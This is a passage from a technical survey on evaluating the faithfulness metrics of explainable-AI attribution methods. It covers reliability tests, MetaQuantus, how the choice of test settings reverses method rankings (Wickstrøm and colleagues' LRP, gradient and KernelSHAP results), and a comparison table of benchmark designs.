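For a large trained network, the correct explanation is usually unknown, but researchers can still check whether a metric behaves sensibly. One way is to use reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. If several questionnaires are all meant to measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the others. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied such tests to saliency metrics in 2020 and found that the metrics don't measure the same notion of fidelity. This fits the four-feature example, where each metric measures something different. Agreement would not have proved the metrics right, since they could all share the same bias.

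*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework that tests whether a metric's results stay much the same under slight disturbances (resilience to noise) and change under serious disruption (reactivity to randomness). Researchers can also use the framework to choose a metric's settings.

Both properties are necessary but not sufficient. A score that measures how closely an attribution map follows the edges in a photograph would hardly change under slight noise and would fall if the attributions became random, but it would carry no information about which pixels the model uses. Zheng and colleagues used a stronger check when they tested F-Fidelity on degraded explanations with a known order.

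Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, respond to the disagreement by combining existing perturbation tests in one criterion, generalised explanation faithfulness. They object that current practice ignores the model's learned geometry, in which pairs of inputs that look equally far apart can be separated by very different distances. The colour-counting network is an extreme case, since the small step from dark grey to black can disrupt its output completely. Hedström and colleagues applied the criterion to text, images and tables, and to a wide range of explanations, including ones written by language models. A single criterion is convenient, but researchers using it still have to make the choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe, and it can't rank all three explanations in the four-feature example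 first.

Another test is to search directly for the explanation with the best score and check whether it makes sense. In the colour-counting network with the extra channels, even a background pixel can change the output when the evaluator turns it black. A search for the lowest deletion score could therefore rank background pixels highly, although the answer key gives them zero. Hase and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens in practice, since the sets of words they selected for a high score did much worse once the model had trained on masked text. A good score is weak evidence of faithfulness when the explanation was optimised for the metric.

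### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

An evaluator can also search over the test's settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues studied how far this could change a result using only settings common in published work. They allowed three step sizes, three fills (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation, for a total of 18 combinations. They used the area under the deletion curve to compare Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the plain gradient and KernelSHAP on four image datasets.

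On MNIST, changing only the fill moved LRP from the worst of the three methods to the best. With uniform noise, LRP scored 25.19, the plain gradient 20.23 and KernelSHAP 23.94, where lower is better. With blurring, LRP scored 19.31, the plain gradient 22.96 and KernelSHAP 24.87.

They then searched for the settings that most favoured each method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three score best. Lower scores are better in this table, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

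| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Across the four datasets, the favoured method wasn't already first in eight cases, and the search moved it into first place in three of them. On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first whichever method the settings were meant to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 points to 0.45.

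Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried to improve the score of one method at a time, and lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. Much of this improvement probably comes from removing more pixels per step and has nothing to do with the explanations. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps, while removing 56 at a time takes 14. The published scores appear to add up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps, so larger steps lower the score. In another search on MNIST, the scores of all three methods fell by about half and their order stayed the same. Dividing by the number of steps, as in the formulas at the start, avoids this problem but does not prevent the reversals within a row.

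As a remedy, they propose ranking the methods under every allowed combination of settings and averaging the ranks. LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41 when averaged over the four datasets, where lower is better. The plain gradient had come first on three of the four datasets under the default settings, so a study that used only those settings would have recommended the method with the worst average rank.

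Averaging makes it harder to select a convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to allow. It also gives a poor fill the same weight as a good one. If most of the allowed fills cause the same kind of distribution shift, the average will reflect that shift. The standard deviations of the ranks across settings ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the 0.02 difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

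### The benchmark designs compared

The table lists the main designs that limit distribution shift or test the metrics themselves. The third column shows what counts as correct in each design.

| Design | What keeps inputs in distribution | What serves as the answer | What was found | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI-Bench: synthetic tables | Replacement values from the exact conditional distribution | Conditional Shapley values of the trained model | One method came first on monotonicity and last on Shapley agreement | Shapley values can credit features the model ignores |
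| FunnyBirds (Hesse and colleagues): rendered birds | New renderings without the part, also used in training | The model's response to missing parts, and the sets of parts that identify a class | Preservation and single deletion hardly agreed (correlation about 0.2) | Parts that can replace each other seem unimportant one at a time |
| BackX: planted triggers | Pixels from the clean version of the same image | The trigger | Gradient-based methods generally beat coarse heat maps | Fine triggers favour detailed maps, and partial triggers are unfamiliar |
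| FUD: diffusion fill | Generated pixels that avoid the original class | None; smooth curves and natural images count as success | Smoother curves than insertion and deletion in all 22 comparisons | The fill itself lowers the model's confidence |
| F-Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues): fine-tuned copy | Training on random masks, and a limit on how much the test removes | The order of increasingly degraded explanations | Perfect order for SmoothGrad-Squared, but a correlation of 0.26 for LayerCAM on CIFAR-100 | The copy may use different features from the original |
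| AttributionLab (Zhang and colleagues): hand-set network | A version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours | The pixels that the network counts | Better agreement without the disruption, but not a correct order | Different answer keys for the two networks, and only eight methods |
| Linear models (Iselborn and colleagues) | Nothing, but a linear model responds in the same way everywhere | The model's weights | A removal test rated the exact gradient barely above random | The weights and the test answer different questions |
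| Edited language models (*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*) | Nothing | Written explanations that match the edit | No metric beat chance on every model and task | The model may still use its original knowledge |
| Varied settings (Wickstrøm and colleagues) | Nothing | None; the study compares results across settings | Chosen settings changed the winner in three of eight cases | Raw scores depend on the number of steps |
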